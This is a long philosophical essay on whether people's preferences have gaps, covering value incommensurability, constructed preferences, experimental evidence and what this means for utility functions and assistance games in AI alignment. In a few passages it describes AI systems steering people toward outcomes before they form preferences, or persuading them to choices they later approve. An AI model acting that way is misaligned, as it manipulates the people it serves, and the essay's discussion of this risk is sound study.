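A ranking can have gaps and still be mathematically orderly. The main reason to think that people have such rankings comes from conflicts between values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy, loyalty and other basic values share no common measure. Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026) interprets Berlin as saying that there are no correct weights for these values to discover, however much anyone learns.

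The existence of several values does not prove that some preferences are missing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Mara, for example, would presumably give up a little privacy to save her sister's life. The argument depends on particular conflicts that cannot be settled by weighing the values involved.

Cailloux and Destercke describe a decision rule that shows how this can happen even when all the facts are known. Suppose the treatment scores 1 for closeness, 1 for practical help and 0 for privacy, while staying as she is scores 0, 0 and 2. Under the rule, one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and is not worse by 2 or more on any. Staying as she is doesn't meet this test because it does well only on privacy. The treatment does better on closeness and help, but it doesn't meet the test either because it is worse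 by 2 on privacy. Mara would know every score and still have no ranking. She doesn't have to follow this rule, but it doesn't seem confused, and many people do treat a large enough loss as a veto.

Joseph Raz thinks that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. He imagines somebody offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The person's indignation expresses a belief that companionship and money are not comparable, and Raz holds that people need this belief to be capable of companionship. If companionship were instead worth more than the money, everyone who accepted such an offer would be acting against reason, and Raz denies that they are. Chang objects that comparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That is a problem for a theory of value, but less of one for a theory of preference, since Mara's preferences can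 depend on how she lives. A bigger difficulty is that indignant people usually turn the money down, which looks a lot like having a preference.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not clearly be more creative than Mozart. Chang imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are not equal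 and neither is better, Chang concludes that they are on a par.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument does look like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. But this dispute doesn't affect whether there are gaps in preferences. If X and O are on a par for Mara, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good, so her preference is missing just as it would be if they were incomparable.

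A person can still have a preference when the values at stake don't rank the options. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz draws on the idea that something is good if it is fitting to favour it, and says two options are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one. Mara could therefore prefer to stay as she is and still think that a friend who preferred the treatment was making no mistake. So a conflict of values makes it possible and excusable for her to have no preference, but doesn't guarantee that she has none.

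### How a new case can outrun a concept

Novelty may create gaps in a different way. Mara's values involve concepts such as privacy and selfhood, which she learned in a world where nobody shared memories. If people could share memories, there may be no settled way to apply those concepts.

In ordinary life, being able to decide who learns your secrets goes together with having thoughts that nobody else can see. Mara has always valued both as "privacy" and has never had to choose between them. The treatment would separate them, because she would freely decide to share everything with her sister and so have no private thoughts left. If privacy means control, the treatment might be acceptable, as it is under u₁, but if it means having an inner life that is hers alone, the treatment looks bad, as it does under u₂. Mara's past words, actions and thoughts may not favour either meaning.

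This is different from not knowing what the treatment is like, a main concern of L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. Suppose the clinic could give Mara a perfect preview, a week of shared memory that wears off and leaves her values as they were. She would then know what the treatment is like, but she might still not know whether to call what she had lost "privacy", because her difficulty is with the standard she would judge the experience by. By contrast, someone wondering whether they like durian can usually find out with one bite, because "tasty" applies to the new fruit in the same way as to old ones.

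One objection is that people often extend old concepts to new cases by asking why they cared in the first place. If Mara valued privacy only because gossip had once hurt her, and her sister never gossips, that reason is enough to settle the new case. Her preference would then be like Alice's preference about lava, and an assistant could discover it. But Mara may have had several reasons for valuing privacy, and the treatment may separate those too. The argument for missing preferences therefore makes gaps in novel states plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

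Spizzirri gives two examples of words whose meaning splits as AI systems change the world. Developers may train a system to be transparent while "transparency" just means giving clear explanations. If the system later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, "transparency" could mean either clarity or faithfulness. Similarly, "consent" may mean explicit approval until an assistant builds such a close rapport with people that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri argues that more preference data cannot fix this, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

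These examples are weaker evidence for missing preferences than they first appear. Once someone explains the difference, most people would surely want a faithful explanation instead of a merely clear one. Their preference was unknown, and perhaps nobody had asked about it, but their reasons for wanting transparency already favoured one meaning. Cases like Mara's are harder because explaining the difference in full may not help.

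### What this means for utility functions and assistance games

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the point about values to utility functions in general. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling such decisions in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines these evaluations into a ranking as far as possible, and then decides. Modelling someone with a utility function assumes that the second stage always produces a complete ranking.

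For narrow tasks this may do no harm. Someone planning a train journey will usually trade time against money easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are often willing to combine their values within a single context, but they object to treating the result as a complete description of what a person values. They conclude that utility functions can only approximate human preferences, and they cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. They also deny that rationality requires completeness, and reject the money-pump argument for it.

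They are especially worried about AI systems that rank outcomes before people have done so. Such a system might steer people towards certain careers or forms of society because it calculates that these are best, although those people have not yet formed a preference. Mara's assistant could do the same on a smaller scale. Its averages of 5.5 and 5 give it a reason to favour the treatment, but no one could tell from those numbers that the reason came from the averaging and not from her.

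Spizzirri directs the argument at assistance games in particular, because every hypothesis in them assigns the person a utility function. If the person's values are incommensurable, Spizzirri writes, the true utility function that the assistant tries to estimate "does not exist".

As a conditional claim, this is right. One genuine gap rules out a utility function that represents all of a person's preferences exactly. But Spizzirri also treats Berlin's argument as showing that people lack such functions, which goes too far, because Berlin's pluralism does not establish that any particular pair of options is unranked. And even if a person had no preference about shared memory, an assistant could still learn a good utility function for their grocery choices.

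Spizzirri is also sceptical of systems that keep several objectives and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri thinks that when such a system has to act, it must weight the objectives implicitly, choose arbitrarily or hand the decision to a human, and that choosing arbitrarily means giving up the claim to be aligned with anyone's values. That seems too harsh. According to a standard that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sen, a choice is justified if no available alternative is better. If Mara truly has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona, an assistant that picks one at random has not acted against her values. Picking a permanent treatment at random is much more worrying, but that is because Mara may want to make that decision herself, not because one option must be better.

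### Is the gap only vagueness?

John Broome accepts that hard comparisons are common but attributes them to vagueness, meaning that it may be neither true nor false that one option is better than the other. If the options were incommensurable instead, it would be false that either was better and false that they were equal.

Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. The argument relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that O is better than X, and not false that X is better than O, then X is better than O. Suppose the clinic raises its payment to Mara a pound at a time. Over some range of payments it is false that either option is better, and for very large payments X is better. The upper edge of that range is presumably vague, so at some payments it is false that O is better, but neither true nor false that X is. By the collapsing principle, X is better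 at those payments, so they are not borderline. The range therefore cannot have a vague upper edge, and since such a range surely would have one, Broome concludes that there is no such range.

The weak point is the collapsing principle. At a borderline payment, X's only advantage is that it is not definitely false that X is better than O, which seems too little to make X the better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle controversial and lists several philosophers who have offered counterexamples. Rabinowicz also constructs a model of value with both incommensurable options and vague boundaries, which suggests that the two can coexist.

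Broome's view does expose a flaw in using a set of utility functions. With u₁ and u₂, the gap ends when X has gained exactly 3, but a precise edge to Mara's gap is as odd as a precise point of equality. Using a set to avoid false precision replaces one sharp boundary with two, so it would be better to let the set's boundaries be vague too.

Vagueness would make little difference to Mara's assistant, though. On a common account of vagueness, a statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. If u₁ and u₂ are both acceptable ways of making "what Mara prefers" precise, then "Mara prefers X" is true under one and false under the other, so it is not true. The unanimity rule applies the same test. On this account, it is still true that she prefers X, prefers O or is indifferent, but there is no fact about which. An assistant that puts a 50% probability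 on u₁ is therefore trying to learn something that even a person who knew everything about Mara could not tell it.

### Is there always a hidden fact?

Epistemicists reject this last step, holding that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, even if nobody can find out which. If that is true of preferences as well as values, there is an exact payment, perhaps £5,217, at which Mara switches from preferring O to preferring the treatment. Every preference that appears to be missing would then exist but be unknown.

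In one of Chang's replies, you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so you don't seem to be missing anything. This reply is strong for simple tastes but weaker for Mara, who may have much less authority over how a decision about her whole life fits with everything she cares about.

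For harder cases, Chang describes a hiring committee that compares two philosophers by the talent shown in their published work. The members read everything, argue about it and consult experts around the world. They conclude that neither candidate is more talented, and they don't feel that they have merely failed to find the answer. Chang thinks their careful work is positive evidence for their conclusion, and that an epistemicist must explain why people so often make the same mistake. But people can feel sure there is nothing more to find when there is, as Mara might if she had misunderstood one of her own motives.

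Chang also has a more abstract argument, which does not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Adapted to Mara, it goes like this:

1. With a large enough payment she would prefer the treatment, and with a large enough charge she would prefer to stay as she is.
2. A difference of £1 cannot take her from preferring one to preferring the other.
3. So somewhere between the large charge and the large payment there must be an amount at which she prefers neither.
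4. She cannot be indifferent at that amount. If she were, 50p more would make her prefer the treatment and 50p less would make her prefer to stay, and the difference between those amounts is only £1.

An epistemicist will deny step 2 and insist that one particular pound does make the difference, just as one particular hair separates being bald from not being bald. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already believes in hidden boundaries, but it does show that they must accept a cutoff this sharp.

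Unknowable facts are harder to accept about preferences than about values. A fact about which of two lives is better might be independent of what anyone thinks, so it could be hidden from everyone. But a preference is Mara's own, so something about her has to make it true that she switches at £5,217 and not at £5,218. Her choice under pressure can't make it true, because she might toss a coin. Nor can her verdict after ideal reflection, if that verdict depends on whether she meets the siblings or rereads her diaries first. An epistemicist can answer that the fact depends on countless details of her mind in a way nobody could trace. That answer is coherent but gives no independent reason to believe the fact exists.

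Even if epistemicism is true, it helps reward-uncertainty models less than it seems to, because they need a θ that Mara's behaviour can reveal. If the fact about her preference is unknowable in principle, none of her answers or choices could reveal it, and the assistant's probabilities for u₁ and u₂ could settle on the truth only by luck. Some philosophers who explain hard cases by ignorance claim only that the answer is very hard to find. If they are right about Mara, her assistant has something to learn, although it may need far more than her answer to a single question.

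## The view that asking creates the preference

Suppose the clinic's consent form opens with questions about how close Mara would like to be to her sister, and by the last page she wants the treatment. If it had opened with questions about thoughts she would hate anyone to see, she would have wanted to stay as she is. Some psychologists would say that either answer would be a real preference, and that she had neither before she picked up the form.

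In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence about preferences favours the third umpire.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff subtitled his 1991 article on asking people for their values "Is There Anything in There?" An older essay, *Knowing What You Want*, had said that researchers took it on faith that people have reasonably well-defined values, which careful questions can uncover without changing them. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue that people have basic values but must build specific preferences from them, because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. Mara may have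 loved her sister and valued her privacy all her life without ever having a preference about shared memory.

### Choosing and pricing

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people rank the same two things differently depending on how the researcher asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

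- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot.

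This is a preference reversal. If people's choices and prices both reflected a ranking they already had, the two would agree. Slovic's explanation is that people work out the two answers differently. To price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not by enough, so a large prize raises the price. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Replacing the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts.

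The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979. They designed their experiments around thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the worry that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were in charge, but the reversals persisted.

Preference reversals also occur with more serious subjects. When researchers described two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

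None of this proves that people had no preference beforehand, because they might be bad at pricing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that nearly two-thirds of reversals came from "overpricing" the long shot, meaning that people named a price for the bet and then preferred that amount of money to the bet. As Slovic points out, it doesn't follow that the choice was the true preference and the price was the error. Choices are also biased, towards the option that is better on the most prominent feature, such as lives saved. Anyone who believes in a hidden ranking therefore has to say whether prices or choices reveal it, and these experiments give little reason to trust either.

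### Arbitrary prices that fit together

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that an irrelevant number can influence the first price a person names, and that the person's later prices then fit sensibly with that first price. This pattern makes it even harder to learn preferences from people's answers.

In one experiment, 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no amount to the rest. All the participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, pricing each duration three times. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If it was above the participant's price,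 the participant heard the sound and was paid the computer's price. If it was below, the participant didn't hear the sound and wasn't paid. Under these rules, participants did best by naming their true minimum.

People who had been thinking about 50 cents wanted 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for the 10-cent group and 43.9 cents for those who saw no number. Yet every group wanted more for longer durations, and the ratios between their prices were nearly the same. Across all participants, the average was 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60. The groups' prices had not converged after nine rounds.

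The general level of the prices people asked depended on a number the researchers had picked. But within each group, people disliked the noise and consistently wanted more money for more of it, so to someone who saw only one group, their answers would look just like a stable preference.

The order of the questions also mattered. In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, people who had first priced a 100-second sound wanted $5.56 to listen for 300 seconds, while those who had first priced a 600-second sound wanted $3.65. Both groups seem to have started with a rough guess and then adjusted it in the right direction.

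Another experiment used three different sounds, each with its own suggested amount. Some participants saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others saw the same amounts in reverse. If they had treated the amounts as information about the sounds and updated by Bayes' rule, the order should not have mattered. But for the last sound, those who started with 10 cents wanted 45 cents on average, while those who started with 90 wanted 63. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the first answer acts as a precedent for later ones.

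However, the irrelevant numbers changed people's prices much more than their rankings. When participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number they had seen made no detectable difference. In an experiment with ordinary products, the last two digits of people's social security numbers strongly affected what they would pay for a cordless keyboard or a trackball, but over 95% still valued the keyboard more. Mara has to rank X and O, not price them, so these results are weaker evidence about her than they first appear. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe three later studies that are more relevant. They report that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

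The effect on prices is probably also smaller than the 2003 figures suggest. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who saw 50 cents wanted about 29% more than those who saw 10 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original, the difference was about 50%. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new results were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, partly because nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less and had little room to fall.

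Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die to generate a price for a bottle of wine. Those with high rolls then valued the wine at €6.07 on average and those with low rolls at €5.79, but the difference was not significant. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect. The average effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is larger, but it covers many kinds of numerical judgment besides prices. Irrelevant numbers probably influence what people say things are worth to them, though perhaps not much for something as familiar as wine.

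### Whether practice reveals a preference

In 1996, Plott offered a different explanation for results like these, the discovered preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find them, so strange first answers come from inexperience.

Some experiments suggest that feedback matters, as Plott predicted. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In a laboratory test with 62 participants, people who saw the result of each gamble came to weigh probabilities more accurately, while those who chose repeatedly without seeing the results did not.

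But improvement with practice can have other causes. If people lose money whenever their choices and prices conflict, they will learn to make the two agree, whether or not they started with a ranking. Delaney and colleagues distinguish learning about one's own tastes from learning about objective circumstances, such as the rules of a market. A person who gets better at bidding in an auction or weighing probabilities may have learned nothing about what they like.

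A better test is whether people who start with different valuations end up with similar ones. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having groups of six to eight students bid in an auction for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds, bids became more similar within each group, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge. For the 60-second sound, average bids were 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that trading brought people's valuations of the wine closer together, especially in the larger market. The traders may have been influencing one another rather than discovering their own preferences.

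These auctions lasted only about 25 minutes, so they can't show that longer practice would fail. The discovered preference hypothesis is still plausible for wine, which people can buy, drink and buy again.

A novel state rarely allows this kind of practice. Mara would take the treatment once, and because it is permanent, the feedback would come too late. The treatment might also change what she cares about, and then she couldn't infer her earlier preference from her later satisfaction. A temporary trial would help, but she couldn't learn from it what it is like to know that she will never have a private memory again. Some novel states are easier to practise for. A person who moves to a new city can try living without a car for a month and buy one if they miss it.

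### Building a reward from partial models

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has applied a similar idea to assistance games. In the original game, the human knows the true reward function. Armstrong instead considers a human who has only partial models, each a simplified mental picture of a situation in which the person has clear preferences. The words and concepts in these models have a firm meaning only in ordinary circumstances. The "true" reward is then the output of a process that combines the models, and this process may fail.

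Armstrong imagines an AI asking someone what they really want. The person answers that they want money and, when the AI checks, says they are sure. An AI that assumes people know their true reward may devote itself to making money, with disastrous results. One that assumes people have partial models will keep asking, and might ask how the person would feel about having plenty of money but being unable to buy anything and being despised by everyone.

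This is a good argument against assuming that people know what they want, but not against assuming that there is a fixed θ. An AI that thought the person only partly understood their own fixed θ would have the same reason to ask the extra question. And a sensible Bayesian learner would not be certain after two short answers. Besides, nearly everyone already dislikes being despised, so the follow-up question probably uncovers an existing preference. By contrast, Mara might have to decide on the spot what she thought if her assistant asked how she would feel about her sister coming to remember Mara's first love more vividly than Mara did.

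Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States. The figure was 73% when a question about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union came first. Armstrong calls the values of people whose answers depend on the order "underdetermined" and thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one.

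The order of the questions affected the answers to both. Support for the American journalists was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second, perhaps because the communist question had made people think of national security. One might argue that 73% is the more accurate figure for the communist journalists, because the question about American journalists reminded people of a principle of fairness that they already held. That argument needs a reason to count one reminder as a help and the other as a distortion, and the reason can't depend on which answer one prefers.

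Armstrong expects people's views about future issues to be even less determined than their present views. There may be several safe ways to settle them, and choosing between those ways is a value judgement. If an AI settles these views, the choice also gives it an opportunity to steer the result.

### Designing for preferences that change

Doctors already face a version of this problem when they seek informed consent. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if a doctor's explanation of the options helps create the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim to have merely supplied information and left the decision to the patient. MacLean thinks doctors should accept that they help form the preference and try to do so without dominating the patient.

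Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want AI designers to take a similar approach. They start from the premise that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people construct them through interaction, including when someone asks about them. They conclude that the model should include the AI's influence on preferences.

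Their model describes an interaction at each time t with five quantities: the state of the world xₜ, the person's preferences θₜ, the person's beliefs bₜ, the AI's action aₜ, and the way the system presents information and asks questions, mₜ. Together they determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

In the original assistance game, a question can only reveal θ, but here it can change θ. For example, the opening of Mara's consent form is part of m, and it affects her θ on the next page.

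An AI that only tried to satisfy θ could do so by giving Mara preferences that are easy to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran instead want the AI to improve her estimated well-being over the whole interaction, within limits on how it may change her. They would limit how much conflict it may cause between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, and how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back with the preferences she has at the end. They also want to limit manipulation and protect the accuracy of her beliefs.

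Including the AI's influence in the model is sensible, since an AI can't weigh an effect that its model rules out. But approval in hindsight is a poor safeguard by itself. An assistant could persuade Mara to take the treatment and be glad she took it, or to refuse it and be glad she refused, and she would approve in either case. The limit on manipulation would have to exclude such cases, which requires a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable.

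The proposal still relies on a hidden target, which Kanwal and Tran call the person's "true experienced well-being" and which includes how well the person's preferences are satisfied. If Mara could live equally well with or without the treatment, with different preferences in each case, it isn't obvious that this target ranks the two lives. Because the model assigns a preference state θₜ at every moment, it suits preferences that change better than ones that don't exist yet.

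It is also unclear how often merely making a choice changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that it does, especially when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. *Does choice change preferences* found no such effect in a large preregistered experiment with money lotteries. But lotteries have clear payoffs and odds, so the result is weak evidence about choices like Mara's.

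### How this differs from a gap that stays open

If Mara's preferences are simply incomplete, she could read both versions of the consent form and still have no preference, because both utility functions from the previous section still count. If she constructs her preference, whichever form she reads first may give her one. The form about closeness might lead her to judge the options only by u₁, which favours the treatment, and the form about privacy only by u₂, which favours staying as she is.

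Both accounts could be true of her at different times. She might have had no preference for weeks and then developed one while filling in the form. She might also have no preference after filling in either form, since a question is not guaranteed to produce one.

If a question does create a preference, the small-improvement test may no longer reveal that the preference was missing before. Once the form about closeness has led Mara to prefer X to O, she will presumably prefer X+ to O as well. Her answers will look like those of someone who had wanted the treatment all along. Her assistant can't go back and ask her about privacy first to see whether she would have answered differently. Ariely and colleagues could detect the influence of their starting numbers only because they gave different numbers to different people.

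## Whether choices can show that a preference is missing

Mara has told her assistant that she can't decide about the treatment. She may have a hidden preference, or she may have none. If nothing she said or did could show which is true, the distinction would be of little use to an assistant that learns from her words and actions.

Economists have looked for decades for evidence that a preference is missing. Danan (2005) notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that inferring preferences from choices is straightforward if one assumes that preferences are complete. Under that assumption, if Mara picks X over O, she must find X at least as good. Without it, she may have no preference between them and have picked X only because she had to pick something. *Are preferences incomplete?* describes a missing preference as an inability to compare options, which choices cannot reveal directly.

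Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs. A person without a preference might fail the small-improvement test, contradict herself when asked twice, pay to postpone the decision, leave it to chance, or say that she can't compare the options. Much of this work tries to distinguish a missing preference from indifference, and Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices may be enough to tell them apart. Mara's assistant has a harder problem because it must also distinguish a missing preference from an unknown one.

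### Paying to postpone

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had participants choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone a choice to a later session at a small cost. The cost was meant to rule out indifference, since someone who finds two options exactly equal loses nothing by picking one immediately. Participants did postpone choices, and the researchers concluded that people's preferences were "significantly incomplete".

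Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues did something similar with real goods in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022). One group had to choose between headsets, while another could pay a little to put off choosing until the end of the experiment. About 35% of participants used this option, and choices were more consistent in the group that had it.

A defender of hidden preferences can reasonably reply that someone with an unknown preference should pay to postpone. Mara has more reason to pay for another week if she expects to know her preference by the end of it than if she is sure that more thought won't help. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, list other possible motives, such as wanting to keep one's options open, and point out that Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that participants were learning their preferences during the experiment.

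So paying to postpone is decent evidence against indifference, but if anything it suggests that the person expects to find an answer. What happens after the delay would be more informative. If Mara postponed for a year and was no closer to a decision, it would be less plausible that she only needed time.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered participants a draw from one of two urns, each containing 100 balls that were either red or black. Participants won €15 if they drew the colour they had picked beforehand. They knew the mix in urn A, which changed over 21 questions from all red to all black, five balls at a time. A colleague of the researchers had filled urn B, and nobody else knew its mix. In each question, participants could choose urn A, urn B, or let a fair random device decide.

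This is a small-improvement test with 21 steps. If a participant thinks that urn B is exactly as good as a 40% chance of winning, she should prefer urn A when it offers 45% and urn B when urn A offers 35%. She should therefore leave the choice to chance at most once. The researchers excluded 20 of the 55 participants for choices such as turning down a certain win, though including them gave similar results. Of the other 35, 17 left the choice to chance more than once, mostly in consecutive questions.

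To check whether five balls made too small a difference to notice, the researchers ran a version with a certain payment of €7.50 in place of urn B. Only 10% of those participants left the choice to chance more than once, so the steps were apparently big enough. This result also counts against the idea that people use the random device to avoid regret, since they could have regretted a bad choice in either version.

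A better reply is that some people like to mix. Someone who doesn't know what is in urn B may want to spread her risk across both urns, and so definitely prefer the random device. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran another experiment to separate these explanations. They reasoned that someone who prefers mixing should be willing to pay something for it, so they measured how much people would pay. Among participants who had shown the odd pattern, about half behaved as if they had a missing preference, about a third as if they liked mixing, and the rest in a way that fitted both. Roughly a quarter of all participants behaved in a way that fitted only a missing preference.

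The experiment by Halevy and colleagues is probably the strictest of this kind. Over 12 rounds, 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. They could bet on the left shape, the right shape, or a mix of the two. For each bet, they also gave the lowest chance of winning at which they would take a lottery instead, and they could answer with a range. If the offered lottery's chance of winning fell inside the range, they were randomly given either the lottery or the bet.

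Some combinations of answers are incompatible with almost any complete preferences. Suppose a participant gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes:

1. Offered a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, she chooses to toss a coin between the lottery and the left bet. She does the same with the right bet.
2. If her preferences are complete, she must find each of these coin tosses at least as good as the lottery.
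3. Assume that a mixture of two things, each at least as good as the lottery, is also at least as good as the lottery. Halevy and colleagues make this assumption so that a liking for mixing counts as a complete preference.
4. An equal mixture of the two coin tosses gives her the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.25 = 52.5%.
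5. She must therefore find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize, which is absurd.

Someone with a missing preference avoids the absurdity at step 2. If she tosses the coin because she cannot compare the bet with the lottery, she need not judge the coin toss to be as good as the lottery.

Participants gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds their answers were incompatible with complete preferences in this way. They mixed their bets in 63% of all rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and a liking for mixing another 38%, which leaves 30% that neither could explain.

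The difficulty may come from comparing options that differ in several ways. Participants were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares (58% correct) and the larger of two rectangles (55%), but their answers were incompatible with complete preferences in 28% of the rounds with rectangles and 19% of those with squares. Rectangles, unlike squares, can differ in height and width separately.

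But these gaps are in people's beliefs, as in Bewley's theory, whereas Mara's may be in her tastes. All the participants wanted to win, and measuring the shapes with a ruler would have shown them which one to bet on, just as emptying urn B would have helped them choose between the urns. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people's rankings can have gaps at a given moment, but not that those gaps would remain if people had full information. If Mara tosses a coin, her assistant can't conclude that she has nothing more to find out.

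### Saying "I don't know"

The most direct approach is to let people say that they can't rank the options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had 639 people compare simple gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers told them that an algorithm would later pick a gamble for them based on the tastes it inferred from their answers, ignoring any question they had answered with "I don't know". This gave participants a reason to choose that answer when they were unsure.

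About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They didn't seem to confuse not knowing with indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles that people couldn't rank also had less similar payoffs than those they ranked equal.

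This experiment, unlike those with urns and shapes, also tested whether the gaps came from missing facts. Two further groups, each of about 150 people, knew every payoff and the exact probability of every outcome, and 37% of them still said "I don't know" at least once. This is the best evidence in these experiments that gaps can remain even when people have full information about the options.

The participants may still have lacked information about themselves. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the gaps to "imprecise tastes", and their example is someone who is unsure how much risk she can tolerate. She might have no exact tolerance, or she might have one she hasn't discovered. When the researchers asked people why they had said "I don't know", 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which sounds more like an unknown preference than a missing one. Only 17% said they didn't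 know how to compare the gambles.

People also gave the same answer when they lacked information. For another group of 200, the researchers hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as formulas containing the hidden amounts. About half the participants said they didn't know how they ranked the gambles with formulas, and 76% said so at least once during the experiment. Mara's assistant should therefore let her choose between "I haven't worked it out yet" and "I've compared them and neither seems better". She might be wrong about which applies to her, but the assistant would know what she thinks.

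Nielsen and Rigotti also applied something like the small-improvement test to their gambles. If someone can't rank gamble p against gamble r, she shouldn't prefer r to an improved version of p that pays more whatever happens. When participants had a strict preference in such cases, they preferred the improved gamble 87% of the time. But someone with a hidden ranking could answer the same way, so this result doesn't show that a preference is missing.

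### Contradictory answers

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable and complete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also made all the comparisons in a version that forced them to pick a gamble. Their forced choices contradicted 14% of the strict preferences they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they don't know they have. If the reversals are counted as gaps, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

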